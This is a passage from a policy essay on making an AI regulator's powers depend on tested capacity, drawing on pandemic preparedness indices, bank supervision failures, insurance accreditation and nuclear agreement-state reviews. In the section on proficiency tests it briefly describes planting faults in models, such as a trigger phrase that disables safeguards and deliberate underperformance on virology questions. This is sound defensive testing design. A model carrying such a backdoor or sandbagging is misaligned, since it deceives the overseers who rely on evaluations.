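Age and undercounting can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues corrected for both. One difference is that they also adjusted deaths for body weight, smoking and air pollution. If well-run health systems reduce these risks, the adjustment removes some of the benefit the researchers were trying to measure.

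A more serious problem is that the association depends on one institute's model of deaths. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that those two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which badly prepared countries undercount. That is a reasonable defence, but IHME's model may itself create some of the association. Where records are missing, it estimates deaths partly from other facts about a country, and those facts may be related to preparedness.

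Jennifer Nuzzo co-authored both Ledesma studies and co-led the 2019 index, and some of the other authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. To their credit, they published the results that were unfavorable to the index.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. Higher scores again went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 points and emerging ones 47, and within each group the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting a small sample makes any link harder to detect, but the most likely explanation is still that much of a country's score reflects how rich and well governed it is. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) also found markedly lower excess mortality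 in richer countries, and there the age correction hardly changed the ranking.

PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that index scores predicted excess deaths well everywhere except on islands, where the two had no meaningful relationship. An island can keep a virus out by closing its borders, even if its laboratories are poor.

The separate parts of the index are more informative than the total. These are some of the correlations with age-adjusted excess deaths that Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023, before allowing for income.

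| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

General qualities of government predicted deaths much better than preparations for epidemics did. The risk environment was also the only category whose association with deaths held under other death estimates. This is a reason to test an AI agency's institutional capacity as seriously as its skill with models. The result on public trust applies less well to AI agencies, because a pandemic response depends on the choices of millions of people, while an AI agency deals mainly with a few companies.

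The index's developers have said that its scores cannot predict how a country will respond to an outbreak. A legislature that makes an AI regulator's power depend on a capacity score needs that score to make a very similar prediction about how well the regulator will use the power.

### Two failures in highly rated systems

The United States scored 98.2 out of 100 on the index for detecting and reporting epidemics, the highest score in the world. In February 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent state laboratories test kits that could give positive results on virus-free samples, partly because of contamination at the CDC. Many laboratories could not begin testing until the end of the month, and by then the virus was spreading.

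Britain had the world's highest score for rapid response, 91.9. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,841 positive cases in England reached contact tracers late because a spreadsheet had hit its row limit and dropped the excess records. These were 15% to 20% of all cases, and nobody noticed the error until 3 October.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used the accident as a natural experiment, comparing what happened next in areas that by chance had lost many cases and areas that had lost few. They estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths. The size of the effect is uncertain. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), found one natural experiment on a failure of contact tracing, rated it high quality, and judged its results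 "not suggestive" of a benefit from tracing.

A researcher who checked whether these countries had national laboratories and a system for following up cases would have correctly found that they did. To find the faults, someone had to send a sample or a record through the system and check the result. If a tester had planted 20 fictitious cases in the week of the spreadsheet error, there would have been at least a 96% chance that the system lost one or more of them (1 − 0.85²⁰). The same test in a quiet week in August would have found nothing wrong, because the file still had room. A test of an AI agency should therefore use the workload of its busiest month, when three developers release models at once and the test records run into the tens of thousands.

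### Looking capable

An organisation can copy the outward form of a capable one without being able to do the work. The researchers who warned of premature load bearing call this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless insects that escape birds because they look like wasps. The little-used courthouse in Solomon Islands is an example.

An AI agency can mimic a capable regulator without being dishonest. It could publish a testing method modelled on that of Britain's AI Security Institute, appoint an eminent adviser, rent a secure building and issue a report every quarter, and its staff might believe they were overseeing the industry. If the agency receives money and powers for having the building and the reports, its staff have little reason to check whether its conclusions are correct.

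A capacity condition makes this temptation stronger. No government gained or lost legal powers because of its place in the GHS Index, but an agency whose powers depend on a score will try to raise it, starting with whatever is easiest to improve, which is usually the paperwork.

### Existing scorecards for AI governance

Existing scorecards for AI governance mostly assess paperwork. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most are relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A regulator that exists mainly in name and cannot check developers' claims would produce this pattern, but so would a serious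 new agency that is still hiring.

The conference warns readers not to treat the results as a judgement or ranking of any country's capacity. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, all of which develop AI. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the findings, but an assessor who decided whether a regulator gained legal powers would need to be more independent of the industry.

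*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* covers seven countries and the European Union. It ties every score to a particular provision in an official document, so readers can check the score against its source and dispute it. It also keeps a country's wealth and computing power out of the score, which avoids a problem Jang and colleagues found in the GHS Index, where a rich country could look well prepared partly because it was rich. But the general condition of a country's government was the best predictor of deaths from COVID-19, so a scorecard that leaves out such background may lose some predictive value. The framework does not estimate how well enforcement works.

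Neither scorecard could support a readiness finding, because both rate whole jurisdictions and a readiness finding concerns one agency and one power. The EU's AI Office would score well on legal authority, but a scorecard of legal texts cannot show whether 36 people can evaluate a model that conceals its capabilities.

### Inputs, exercises and planted faults

A test for an AI agency could begin with its staff, budget, equipment and security clearances, which an assessor can check in a few days. This check is good for ruling an agency out, because an office with no biologist cannot judge a model's advice on growing a virus. Passing it is poor evidence that the agency is ready, since even an office with several biologists may misjudge that advice.

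In an exercise, the agency rehearses its whole job. The assessor might give it 30 days to examine a model from a fictitious developer whose lawyers object to every request and whose chief executive calls the minister. The agency has to reach a finding, draft an order that a judge would uphold and issue it on time. A test of its scientists alone would not show whether it can draft the order or meet the deadline.

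In a proficiency test, the agency examines cases whose correct answers only the tester knows. Medical laboratories routinely take such tests, using samples sent by an outside body. To test an agency's ability to evaluate models, the tester could take a model with public weights and train a fault into it. One version might drop its safeguards whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and another might perform poorly on virology questions it could answer correctly.

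Compute monitoring needs a different kind of planted case, such as a customer who rents chips through six shell companies. An agency that wants to hold model weights should face hired intruders who try to steal a worthless file of the same size. Even after ten failed break-ins in a row, the chance that the next will succeed could still be 26%, by the formula for unbroken runs given earlier (1 − 0.05¹ᐟ¹⁰).

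Ideally the agency would not know which cases are planted, because otherwise it would assign its best people to them and those people would work late. Developers could include planted models among their real submissions, but they would have to keep the secret and have no part in choosing the faults.

### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose a legislature is happy to empower an agency that finds 90% of faults and wants to keep out one that finds 60%. If an agency finds each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least *c* out of *n* is

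*P*(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *c* to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* faults out of *n*. Setting the pass mark at 80% gives these results.

| Planted faults | Pass mark | Agency that finds 90% passes | Agency that finds 60% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

With five planted faults, a third of the weak agencies would pass. With twenty, the test would pass a weak agency only about one time in twenty, and fail a strong one about as often. But an agency that finds 80% of faults would still pass the twenty-fault test 63% of the time, and distinguishing it as reliably from one that finds 90% would take about 140 faults.

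An agency could find every planted fault by declaring every model faulty, so the test also needs clean models. If the test includes twenty clean models and allows at most two false alarms, an agency that wrongly flags 5% of clean models passes 92% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 30% passes 4% of the time.

That makes forty models. Reading the 4,000 records from a full evaluation like the one described earlier took 1,000 hours, so forty evaluations would take 40,000 hours, or more than a year's work for twenty people. The tester would have to make the cases smaller. If each case covers a single question and produces 100 records, the reading takes 25 hours per case and 1,000 hours in total, which a team of ten can finish in two and a half weeks. But a smaller case is also easier, because the agency knows roughly where to look.

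The planted faults must also differ from one another. Suppose the twenty consist of five copies each of four types, and an agency that can find one copy of a type finds all five. The test is then hardly better than one with four models, and an agency must find all four types to reach 16. An agency with a 90% chance of finding each type would fail 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and one with a 60% chance would pass 13% of the time.

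A tester can plant only faults that somebody knows how to make. An agency can pass and still miss a kind of deception that nobody has thought of, or one that arises by itself in training and looks nothing like the planted version. A pass is therefore better evidence that the agency can detect familiar dangers than that it can detect new ones.

### Why a pass should expire

WHO recommends repeating its evaluation every four to five years. That interval suits laboratories and vaccination programmes, which change slowly, but AI models change too quickly for it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete was doubling every five months. At that pace, the tasks would be about five times as long after one year and nearly 800 times as long after four. Evidence that an agency could supervise models at the start of those four years would therefore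 show very little about whether it could supervise models at the end.

An agency's skill can decline even if none of its staff leave. Suppose faults are harder to find in newer models, and the agency's detection rate falls steadily from 90% to 60% over a year. A two-year certificate would let it keep a power throughout the second year, even though it would probably fail the test for that power. Six months seems a more sensible term, with an earlier retest if developers begin to build models in a new way. Reviews of nuclear programmes also recur, though much less often. Each AI test would need new faults planted in recent models, because an agency can learn to recognise faults it has seen before.

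Repeated testing gives a weak agency more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each test and may try four times, its chance of passing at least once is about 19%. The assessor should therefore combine the results of all recent attempts instead of accepting the best one.

A good agency can also fail the test by chance. An agency that finds 90% of faults and takes the twenty-fault test twice a year for five years has about a 36% chance of failing at least once. If a single failure automatically suspended its powers, a competent inspector could lose access to frontier models. A quick retest with new faults would catch most of these mistakes before the agency lost any powers.

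## Bank supervision: power and capacity out of step

Planted faults can be used to test whether an agency finds problems, but not how companies behave when their supervisor is weak or what a supervisor does about the problems it finds. Banking has decades of evidence on the last two.

Bank examiners get confidential access to a company's books and judge whether its managers understand their own risks. For a large American bank, the Federal Reserve assigns a team that meets the managers regularly, reads their internal risk reports and examines one subject at a time in depth. It runs some of these examinations at several banks at once to compare the banks. Some supervisors also keep resident examiners in banks' offices, an idea that AI companies have begun to copy with outside evaluators. Much of the work is judging models, such as a bank's forecast of how many depositors will leave if interest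 rates rise. As with an AI developer's safety tests, the company knows more about the model than the examiner does.

In bank supervision, the idea that power and capacity should match combines three claims: that giving power to an agency without capacity does harm, that losing capacity does harm, and that a capable agency may still not use its powers. There is strong evidence that losing capacity does harm, but surprisingly little that giving power too early does.

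### Strong powers in many countries

Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002), in *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, asked bank regulators in 107 countries, mostly in 1999, what they could legally do to a bank in trouble, such as reorganise it or declare it insolvent. They combined the answers into an index of supervisory power and compared it with how much banks lent to the private sector, how efficient they were, how many loans had gone bad and whether the country had recently had a banking crisis.

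After allowing for other banking rules, they found no strong link between supervisory power and any of these outcomes. Countries whose supervisors had been in their jobs longer did have more bank lending. That could mean experience matters more than legal authority, or just that well-run countries keep their officials longer.

The effect of supervisory power seemed to depend on the political system. In a country with South Korea's middling level of media freedom, a one-standard-deviation rise in supervisory power was associated with a fall in bank lending equal to 9% of GDP. In a country as open as France, it was associated with a rise of about 7%. A free press may make it harder for officials to misuse their powers.

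A supervisor who can dismiss a bank's managers can also misuse that power by pressing the bank to lend to a minister's friends. *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2005) looked for signs of this in a survey that asked more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries whether corrupt bank officials were an obstacle to their business. It compared their answers with an index of the supervisor's powers built from 14 yes-or-no questions. Moving a country from the 25th to the 75th percentile of supervisory power raised the predicted share of firms that called corruption a major obstacle from 6.8% to 9.2%.

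But countries that gave their supervisors strong powers also tended to have weak courts, ineffective governments and more corruption in general. When Beck and colleagues controlled for any one of these, the link between supervisory power and corrupt lending was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant reduction in corruption from strong powers in countries with good courts and effective governments. But with only 37 countries, such a test could easily miss a modest benefit.

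Both studies found better results for rules that make banks publish accurate accounts and submit to outside audits. In the corruption study, the same move up the rankings for these rules cut the predicted share of firms reporting a major obstacle from 11.1% to 4.9%, and the benefit was clearest in countries with good legal systems. This supports starting disclosure duties early, but the case is weaker for AI than for banks. An AI company's investors have less reason to read its safety report than creditors have to read a bank's accounts, because creditors lose money if the bank fails, while the investors may lose nothing if someone uses the company's model to make a weapon.

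### What these comparisons cannot show

Suppose there are ten badly governed countries, where 12% of firms complain of corrupt lending, and ten well-governed ones, where 4% do. Eight of the badly governed countries and two of the well-governed ones have given their supervisors strong powers, which have no effect on corrupt lending. The average share of firms complaining is then 10.4% in the countries with strong powers and 5.6% in the others. A researcher who compared the two groups could conclude that strong powers nearly double corrupt lending.

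Allowing for the quality of government would remove the error in this example, but real measures of it are rough. Beck and colleagues therefore tried another method, which predicts a country's supervisory rules from its latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence. The link between power and corruption held. However, those three factors probably influence corruption in many ways unrelated to bank supervision, so the result doesn't settle whether supervisory power causes corruption.

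The order of events is also unclear. Barth and colleagues mostly measured supervisors' powers in 1999 but counted crises from the late 1980s onwards, so some governments may have strengthened their supervisors because of a crisis. The researchers had older data on only a few rules, and those rules had changed little.

A supervisor's legal powers are also a poor guide to how strict it is. In Beck and colleagues' sample, Singapore has the lowest score for supervisory power and the United States the highest, yet few bankers would call Singapore's supervisor weak.

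Neither study tests whether power does harm without capacity, which would require comparing agencies that all lack capacity but differ in the strength of their powers. The nearest stand-in for capacity in either study is the effectiveness of the whole government, which covers far more than one agency. The results are a good reason to doubt that legal powers alone make an industry safer, but they don't show that the EU's AI Office does harm by holding its powers while it is still hiring.

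### The office that moved to Dallas

The evidence about lost capacity is much better, because one part of the United States lost its supervisors in a badly planned office move while the rules stayed the same.

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly lent them out as home mortgages. In September 1983, the office responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. The two remaining field supervisors had to share almost 500 associations. Later in the decade, people considered about three per supervisor the normal maximum.

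Kandrac and Schlusche treated the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018) and in a revised version with the same main findings, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). The move suits this purpose because it had nothing to do with the condition of the local lenders. Texans had been asking for it since the 1950s, and the main official reason was that Dallas was easier to reach.

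The researchers compared the district's federally chartered associations, about 170 of them, with those in the rest of the country, which had to follow the same rules. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (change in risky lending in the district) − (change in risky lending elsewhere)

If risky lending rose by 6% of assets in the district and by 1% elsewhere, the estimated effect of losing supervisors would be five percentage points. This estimate relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had in the year before the move.

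After allowing for local conditions, risky property investments, such as loans for offices and land development, rose by about 3.5% of assets more in the district than elsewhere, on average. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7%. The district's associations also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, was slightly higher than elsewhere, but only because of accounting devices. Without those, it was lower by about 1% of assets, when the average association reported capital of only about 3.5%.

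Texas had an oil and property boom in those years, which might have produced the same pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which also had little oil but belonged to another district, and found a similar increase in risk in Arkansas. Commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had a different supervisor, showed no increase. At the start of 1986 the other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners to Dallas for six weeks, and the gap in risky lending stopped growing when they arrived. All of this is hard to explain by anything except supervision.

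The effect on failures is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche calculated that the extra risk raised an association's chance of failing by about five percentage points. They attributed 24 additional failures to it, which cost the public insurance fund $5.4 billion. A five-point rise would produce 24 failures only across about 480 associations, so they seem to have applied it to nearly every association in the district. Across the 170 whose lending they studied, it would produce eight or nine. Failures in the district also cost the fund more relative to the associations' size, partly because insolvent ones stayed open longer.

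The associations kept filing the same financial reports, and a separate group of federal examiners kept checking their books, although less often and sometimes for only part of a day. Unlike the supervisors who had left, these examiners had no authority to judge whether a loan was sound or to ask for corrections. If an AI agency lost its best evaluators, developers could likewise keep sending it safety reports that nobody there was able to judge.

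A smaller change in supervisors' attention also seems to matter. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks that get more of their supervisors' time because they are among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. The banks with more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they grew as fast and earned as much as the others. Closer inspection of AI companies may therefore slow them less than its opponents expect, though a bank doesn't have to wait for an examiner before it makes a loan.

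These studies support building and protecting capacity, but give much less support to a rule that suspends an agency's powers as soon as its capacity falls. Such a rule would have left the last two supervisors in Dallas with no authority and the lenders even freer to take risks. Borrowing staff from other districts helped. A capacity condition for AI could work the same way, so that a failed retest first brings in people from another agency, and the power lapses only if they can't repair the problem. The power to hold a copy of a model's weights should be an exception and lapse immediately, because an agency that can no longer guard the copy is a danger for as long as it keeps it.

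### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the power to act and knew about many of its problems, but they were too slow. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. That April, the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reported in a review of its own role that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

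Of those 31 findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six were about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back, and one was about interest rates. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bank's bonds, and the bank took a large loss on selling some of them just before the run. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had not prioritized their findings or focused them on the risks that caused the failure. That criticism is fair about interest rates but less so about liquidity, because the six liquidity findings addressed one of those risks 16 months before the bank failed.

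| Date | What supervisors knew and did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | They issued the six findings on liquidity. They considered rating the bank's governance "deficient" but held back, because colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. |
| May 2022 | They told the bank to fix its board oversight, risk management and internal audit immediately. |
| July 2022 | The bank began to fail its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Supervisors treated this as an operational matter, although it broke a regulation. |
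| August 2022 | They downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and planned an enforcement agreement. |
| December 2022 | Staff warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest weakness in a recession. |
| March 2023 | The bank failed. After more than seven months of work, the agreement was still a draft. |

The review gives several reasons for the delay. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank day to day, but it needed approval from the Federal Reserve Board in Washington for enforcement and usually sought the Board's agreement on ratings too. The Board's lawyers and the California regulator also had to clear the draft agreement, and some of those involved wanted to wait to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it.

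Staff had also become more cautious. After Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which moved it into a category with stricter rules and a different supervisory team. The Federal Reserve assembled that team after the bank had entered the category, and the new staff needed months to understand the bank. The stricter rules also came with long transition periods, so supervisors would not have stress-tested the bank until 2024.

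Supervisors were also short of capacity. Scheduled supervision hours for Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. Across the Federal Reserve System, the number of supervisory staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37%. The case is therefore an example of a capable agency failing to act mainly in the last nine months, when a larger team had serious findings. Nobody can know whether a faster agreement in those months would have saved the bank.

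A later inquiry has reached a similar conclusion. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced the first results of an independent review in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports her account that supervisors knew of the bank's major weaknesses at least nine months before it failed and did not act appropriately. An earlier article, Campbell's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026), describes doubts about the inquiry's neutrality. Those doubts matter when judging who was to blame, but the Federal Reserve's own records support her timing, since the findings about the board, risk management and audit date from 31 May 2022.

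The Board in Washington also graded San Francisco's supervisors every year. From 2019 to 2022 it rated their work on regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective", the top two of four grades. In 2022 its staff wrote that the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank had shown "superior ability". The same staff had helped set the bank's ratings, so they were partly grading their own decisions. Whoever assesses an AI agency should have no part in its casework and should check how long its serious findings stay open as well as how many it makes.

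A legislature could try to prevent such delays by making action automatic once a company crosses a set threshold. Barth and colleagues included powers of this kind in their survey and found no reliable benefit, although their data have the weaknesses described above. A softer rule might suit AI better, because evidence about a model is seldom as clear as a bank's capital ratio. The agency would have 30 days after a serious finding to issue an order or publish its reasons for not doing so. If it took seven months to draft an order, the developer could replace the model several times in that period.

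### Accreditation of insurance supervisors

American insurance supervisors already undergo regular reviews of their capacity. Each state regulates the insurers based there, but an insurer based in Kansas may sell policies in dozens of other states, which then depend on the quality of Kansas's supervision. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), run by the states' chief insurance regulators, has accredited state departments since 1990. According to Insurance Journal's *Kansas Insurance Department Receives 5-Year Accreditation from NAIC* (2021), the programme followed a congressional report that called for closer cooperation and better monitoring by the states.

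A team of independent consultants visits each department at least once every five years, with smaller reviews every year in between, as NAIC (2023) explains. A preliminary review takes place a year before the full one, which gives a weak department time to improve. In its report on Oregon's accreditation, Insurance Journal (2025) lists what the full review covered:

- the state's laws and regulations on insurers
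- how the department analyses and examines insurers' finances
- its management and organisation
- how it licenses new insurers and handles those that move their legal home from one state to another

Guidelines from NAIC (2025) also require contractors to meet standards comparable to those for state employees, disclose conflicts of interest and keep insurers' records confidential. An AI agency that borrows engineers would need similar rules. It would also need stronger security than a promise of confidentiality, given that hackers broke into a US bank regulator between 2023 and 2025.

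A state insurance department without accreditation keeps its legal powers but loses other states' willingness to rely on its work. Captive International's *Idaho, Kentucky, Oklahoma, Vermont renew NAIC accreditation* (2025) describes how accreditation lets other states leave a baseline of financial supervision to an insurer's home state. If the home state isn't accredited, other states may want to examine the insurer themselves, and the company could face several examinations instead of one. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that New York gained accreditation in September 2009. The state had already been supervising one of the country's largest insurance markets without it.

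This penalty is milder than the one in a capacity condition or those at stake in the readiness findings for the US audit board and the European Central Bank, which concerned whether they could take up their powers at all. It lets supervision continue while the department improves. It also gives insurers a reason to want their home supervisor to pass, whereas a company facing a capacity condition may hope that its inspector fails.

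Early in the programme, however, GAO was not convinced that accredited departments could regulate insurers effectively (*Insurance Regulation*, 1992). The standards were mostly general, and review teams interpreted them permissively. The teams also paid too little attention to whether departments used their powers and followed the required practices. NAIC calls its 2025 guidelines "results-oriented", which suggests that it took the criticism seriously but does not show that reviewers have become stricter.

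AI agencies could use accreditation in addition to a capacity condition. Suppose Britain, the EU and the United States agreed to accept one another's model tests, provided that outside reviewers had accredited the agency that ran them. A developer could then have its model tested once instead of three times, and it would want its home agency to have enough staff and money to qualify. The agencies would have to set a demanding standard for accreditation, though, because a developer free to choose would probably pick the most lenient accredited agency.

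## Nuclear inspectorates: access granted in steps

Before an American state can license the hospitals, universities and factories that use radioactive materials, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear regulator, has to find the state's programme good enough. Until then the NRC does the work itself. This is stricter than the rule for insurance, where a state can regulate insurers even if its insurance department has no accreditation. The NRC's rule is the closest working example of a capacity condition, and 41 states now hold powers under it.

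### How a state qualifies

Congress set up the arrangement in 1959, in section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with States*, a governor certifies that the state has an adequate programme for controlling radiation hazards and wants the responsibility. The NRC must then find the programme adequate to protect public health and safety, and compatible with its own. If it finds both, it must sign an agreement with the state, even if it would rather keep the work.

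The NRC keeps some powers however capable a state becomes. It retains authority over reactors, enrichment plants, imports and exports, and a state can regulate plutonium or enriched uranium only in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. Decades of competent hospital inspections do not entitle a state to inspect a reactor. An AI law would also need to separate powers so that competence in using one does not entitle a regulator to another.

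The most recent case with a full public timeline is Connecticut's, which NRC's *Connecticut Agreement Application Process* sets out.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The governor sends a letter of intent | December 2020 |
| The state drafts its application | January 2021 to January 2024 |
| The NRC comments on the draft | April 2024 |
| The governor certifies the programme and formally applies | October 2024 |
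| The NRC publishes the draft agreement for comment | March 2025 |
| The commissioners approve it | August 2025 |
| The state takes over | 30 September 2025 |

Transferring 104 licences took almost five years, and most of the delay was on the applicant's side. Connecticut spent three of those years on its draft, while the NRC took about nine months to approve the formal application.

Indiana became the 41st Agreement State on 24 September 2026 and took over about 213 licences six days later, according to *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The NRC is rewriting its radiation safety rules, according to Cassel's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026), so Indiana will probably have to revise its own rules soon to stay compatible.

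The finding is weak because an applicant has no record of using the power. NRC's *Processing an Agreement* (2022) asks for a description of the programme detailed enough for the commissioners to judge it. This mostly checks laws, procedures and qualifications, and includes nothing like a proficiency test. Section 274 partly makes up for this by letting the NRC train state employees, free of charge if it chooses, and arrange for a state to carry out inspections on its behalf. A state's inspectors can therefore practise on real licensees before the state has its own authority, which answers much of the objection that people learn to inspect only by inspecting.

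The arrangement also lets a state take time to prepare without interrupting oversight. The NRC kept inspecting Connecticut's hospitals while the state prepared. With frontier AI, often no other agency holds the power, so five years of preparation would mean five years without inspection. A legislature could copy section 274 only where an existing body can already use the power safely and is willing to give it up later. The NRC's record of handing over work is encouraging, since the states now oversee nearly 15,000 licences, about 90% of the national total, according to its *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States and Council of Radiation Control* (2026).

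### Reviews after the transfer

The NRC reviews each state programme about every four years, under a scheme called the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program, or IMPEP. Dorman (2022), in *Management Review Board Recommendation of Probation for the Mississippi Agreement State Program*, lists five indicators that apply to every programme:

- technical staffing and training
- the status of the inspection programme, including whether inspections are overdue
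- the technical quality of inspections
- the technical quality of licensing decisions
- the handling of incidents and allegations

Four of the five indicators concern work the programme has already done, which the NRC can't examine when a state first applies. A board of senior NRC managers and one state representative considers the review team's report, and the board's chair settles the result in a public meeting. The NRC's own materials programme goes through the same review, and state officials were co-leading a review of it in June 2026.

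If the result is poor, the NRC has five possible responses.

| Response | When the NRC uses it | What changes for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Two indicators need improvement | More frequent contact with the NRC |
| Heightened oversight | One indicator is unsatisfactory, or three need improvement | An improvement plan, progress reports and regular calls |
| Probation | Weaknesses cast doubt on the programme's ability to protect the public | The same, plus letters to the governor and Congress and a press release |
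| Suspension | The programme is inadequate, but its faults look temporary and the state is committed to fixing them | The NRC takes back some or all of the powers for a time |
| Termination | The programme is inadequate and suspension would not be enough | The NRC takes the powers back |

Only the commissioners can approve probation or anything harsher. They must normally give the state notice and a hearing before suspending or terminating an agreement. In an emergency they can suspend an agreement immediately, but only to the extent the danger requires and only while the emergency lasts.

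### Mississippi's lapse and recovery

The 2017 review of Mississippi's programme found that three of its six indicators needed improvement. The NRC placed the programme on monitoring and ended the monitoring a year later, after a meeting rather than a full review. In November 2021 the programme's director, the leader of its materials team and two inspectors resigned or retired. A review team arrived about three months later and rated four of the six indicators unsatisfactory.

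The timing was lucky, because if those four people had left just after a review, the next full one would normally have been almost four years away.

The team wanted to rate the programme inadequate, which could have led to suspension. The board's chair chose "adequate but needs improvement" because the team had found no immediate danger and the state had begun to correct its faults. The NRC imposed heightened oversight in June 2022 and probation in September. This was only the second probation in the system's history. The first was Georgia's, where auditors had already found too few staff in 2008, according to GPB's *Feds Put Georgia Inspectors On Probation*.

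Mississippi kept its powers throughout its probation. The NRC supplied experienced inspectors to support training and held monthly calls, and other states offered help. By the next review, in February 2023, five of the six indicators had improved and the state had dealt with nine of the ten recommendations made in 2022, as Dorman (2023) reports in *Recommendation to Discontinue the Mississippi Agreement State Program's Probationary Period*. Probation ended in December 2023, and the programme got a clean finding in March 2025.

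*Being on “NRC Probation”*, a 2025 presentation by the Mississippi Agreement State Program, reports that filled positions rose from 11 to 25, but fully qualified materials inspectors only from one to two. It warns that losing one key person in licensing or inspection could cause trouble again. An assessor who only counted employees would have missed this weakness.

Washington State has recovered more slowly. It came under heightened oversight after a review in April 2022 and was still under it in August 2025. Its radioactive materials section had eight new supervisors between 2018 and 2024, and pay was 35% below the industry's. The office's director also complained that dealing with the NRC takes time away from inspections and that the pressure can drive staff away. Anyone designing reviews for an AI agency should take this complaint seriously, because a review can use up some of the capacity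 it is measuring.

Help from other states is also limited. Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the states' organisation, told the commissioners in June 2026 that states are short of staff, training and experts. Some state employees work as contractors in their off hours, doing licensing and inspections for other states, and she doubted that this could last. AI agencies would have the same difficulty if they planned to help one another with staff from the same small pool.

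The NRC can take the work back quickly, as it did in Idaho. In February 1991 it warned the state that it had too few staff and growing backlogs, and asked for a plan within 48 hours. On 25 March the governor returned the agreement, citing severe budget constraints, and by 17 April the NRC was reasserting its authority, according to NRC's *Regulatory Agreement, Idaho* (1991). The NRC could do this because it still had its own inspectors, whereas a government that withdraws a power from its only AI agency has no other agency to give it to.

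### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA inspects only what countries have agreed to let it inspect, and before 1991 that was mainly what they had declared. A country listed its nuclear material and where it was held. Inspectors checked that the list was correct but had little means of checking that it was complete.

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex inspectors had visited for years. They had correctly checked the buildings on their list but had no routine right to enter the others.

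In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents its member countries, reaffirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place. Analysis of samples and other information suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more times than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded to see two sites. North Korea refused, despite the agency's legal power and good evidence, and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

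### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform effort called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to produce proposals within two years. The agency sorted the proposed measures into those it could use under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority.

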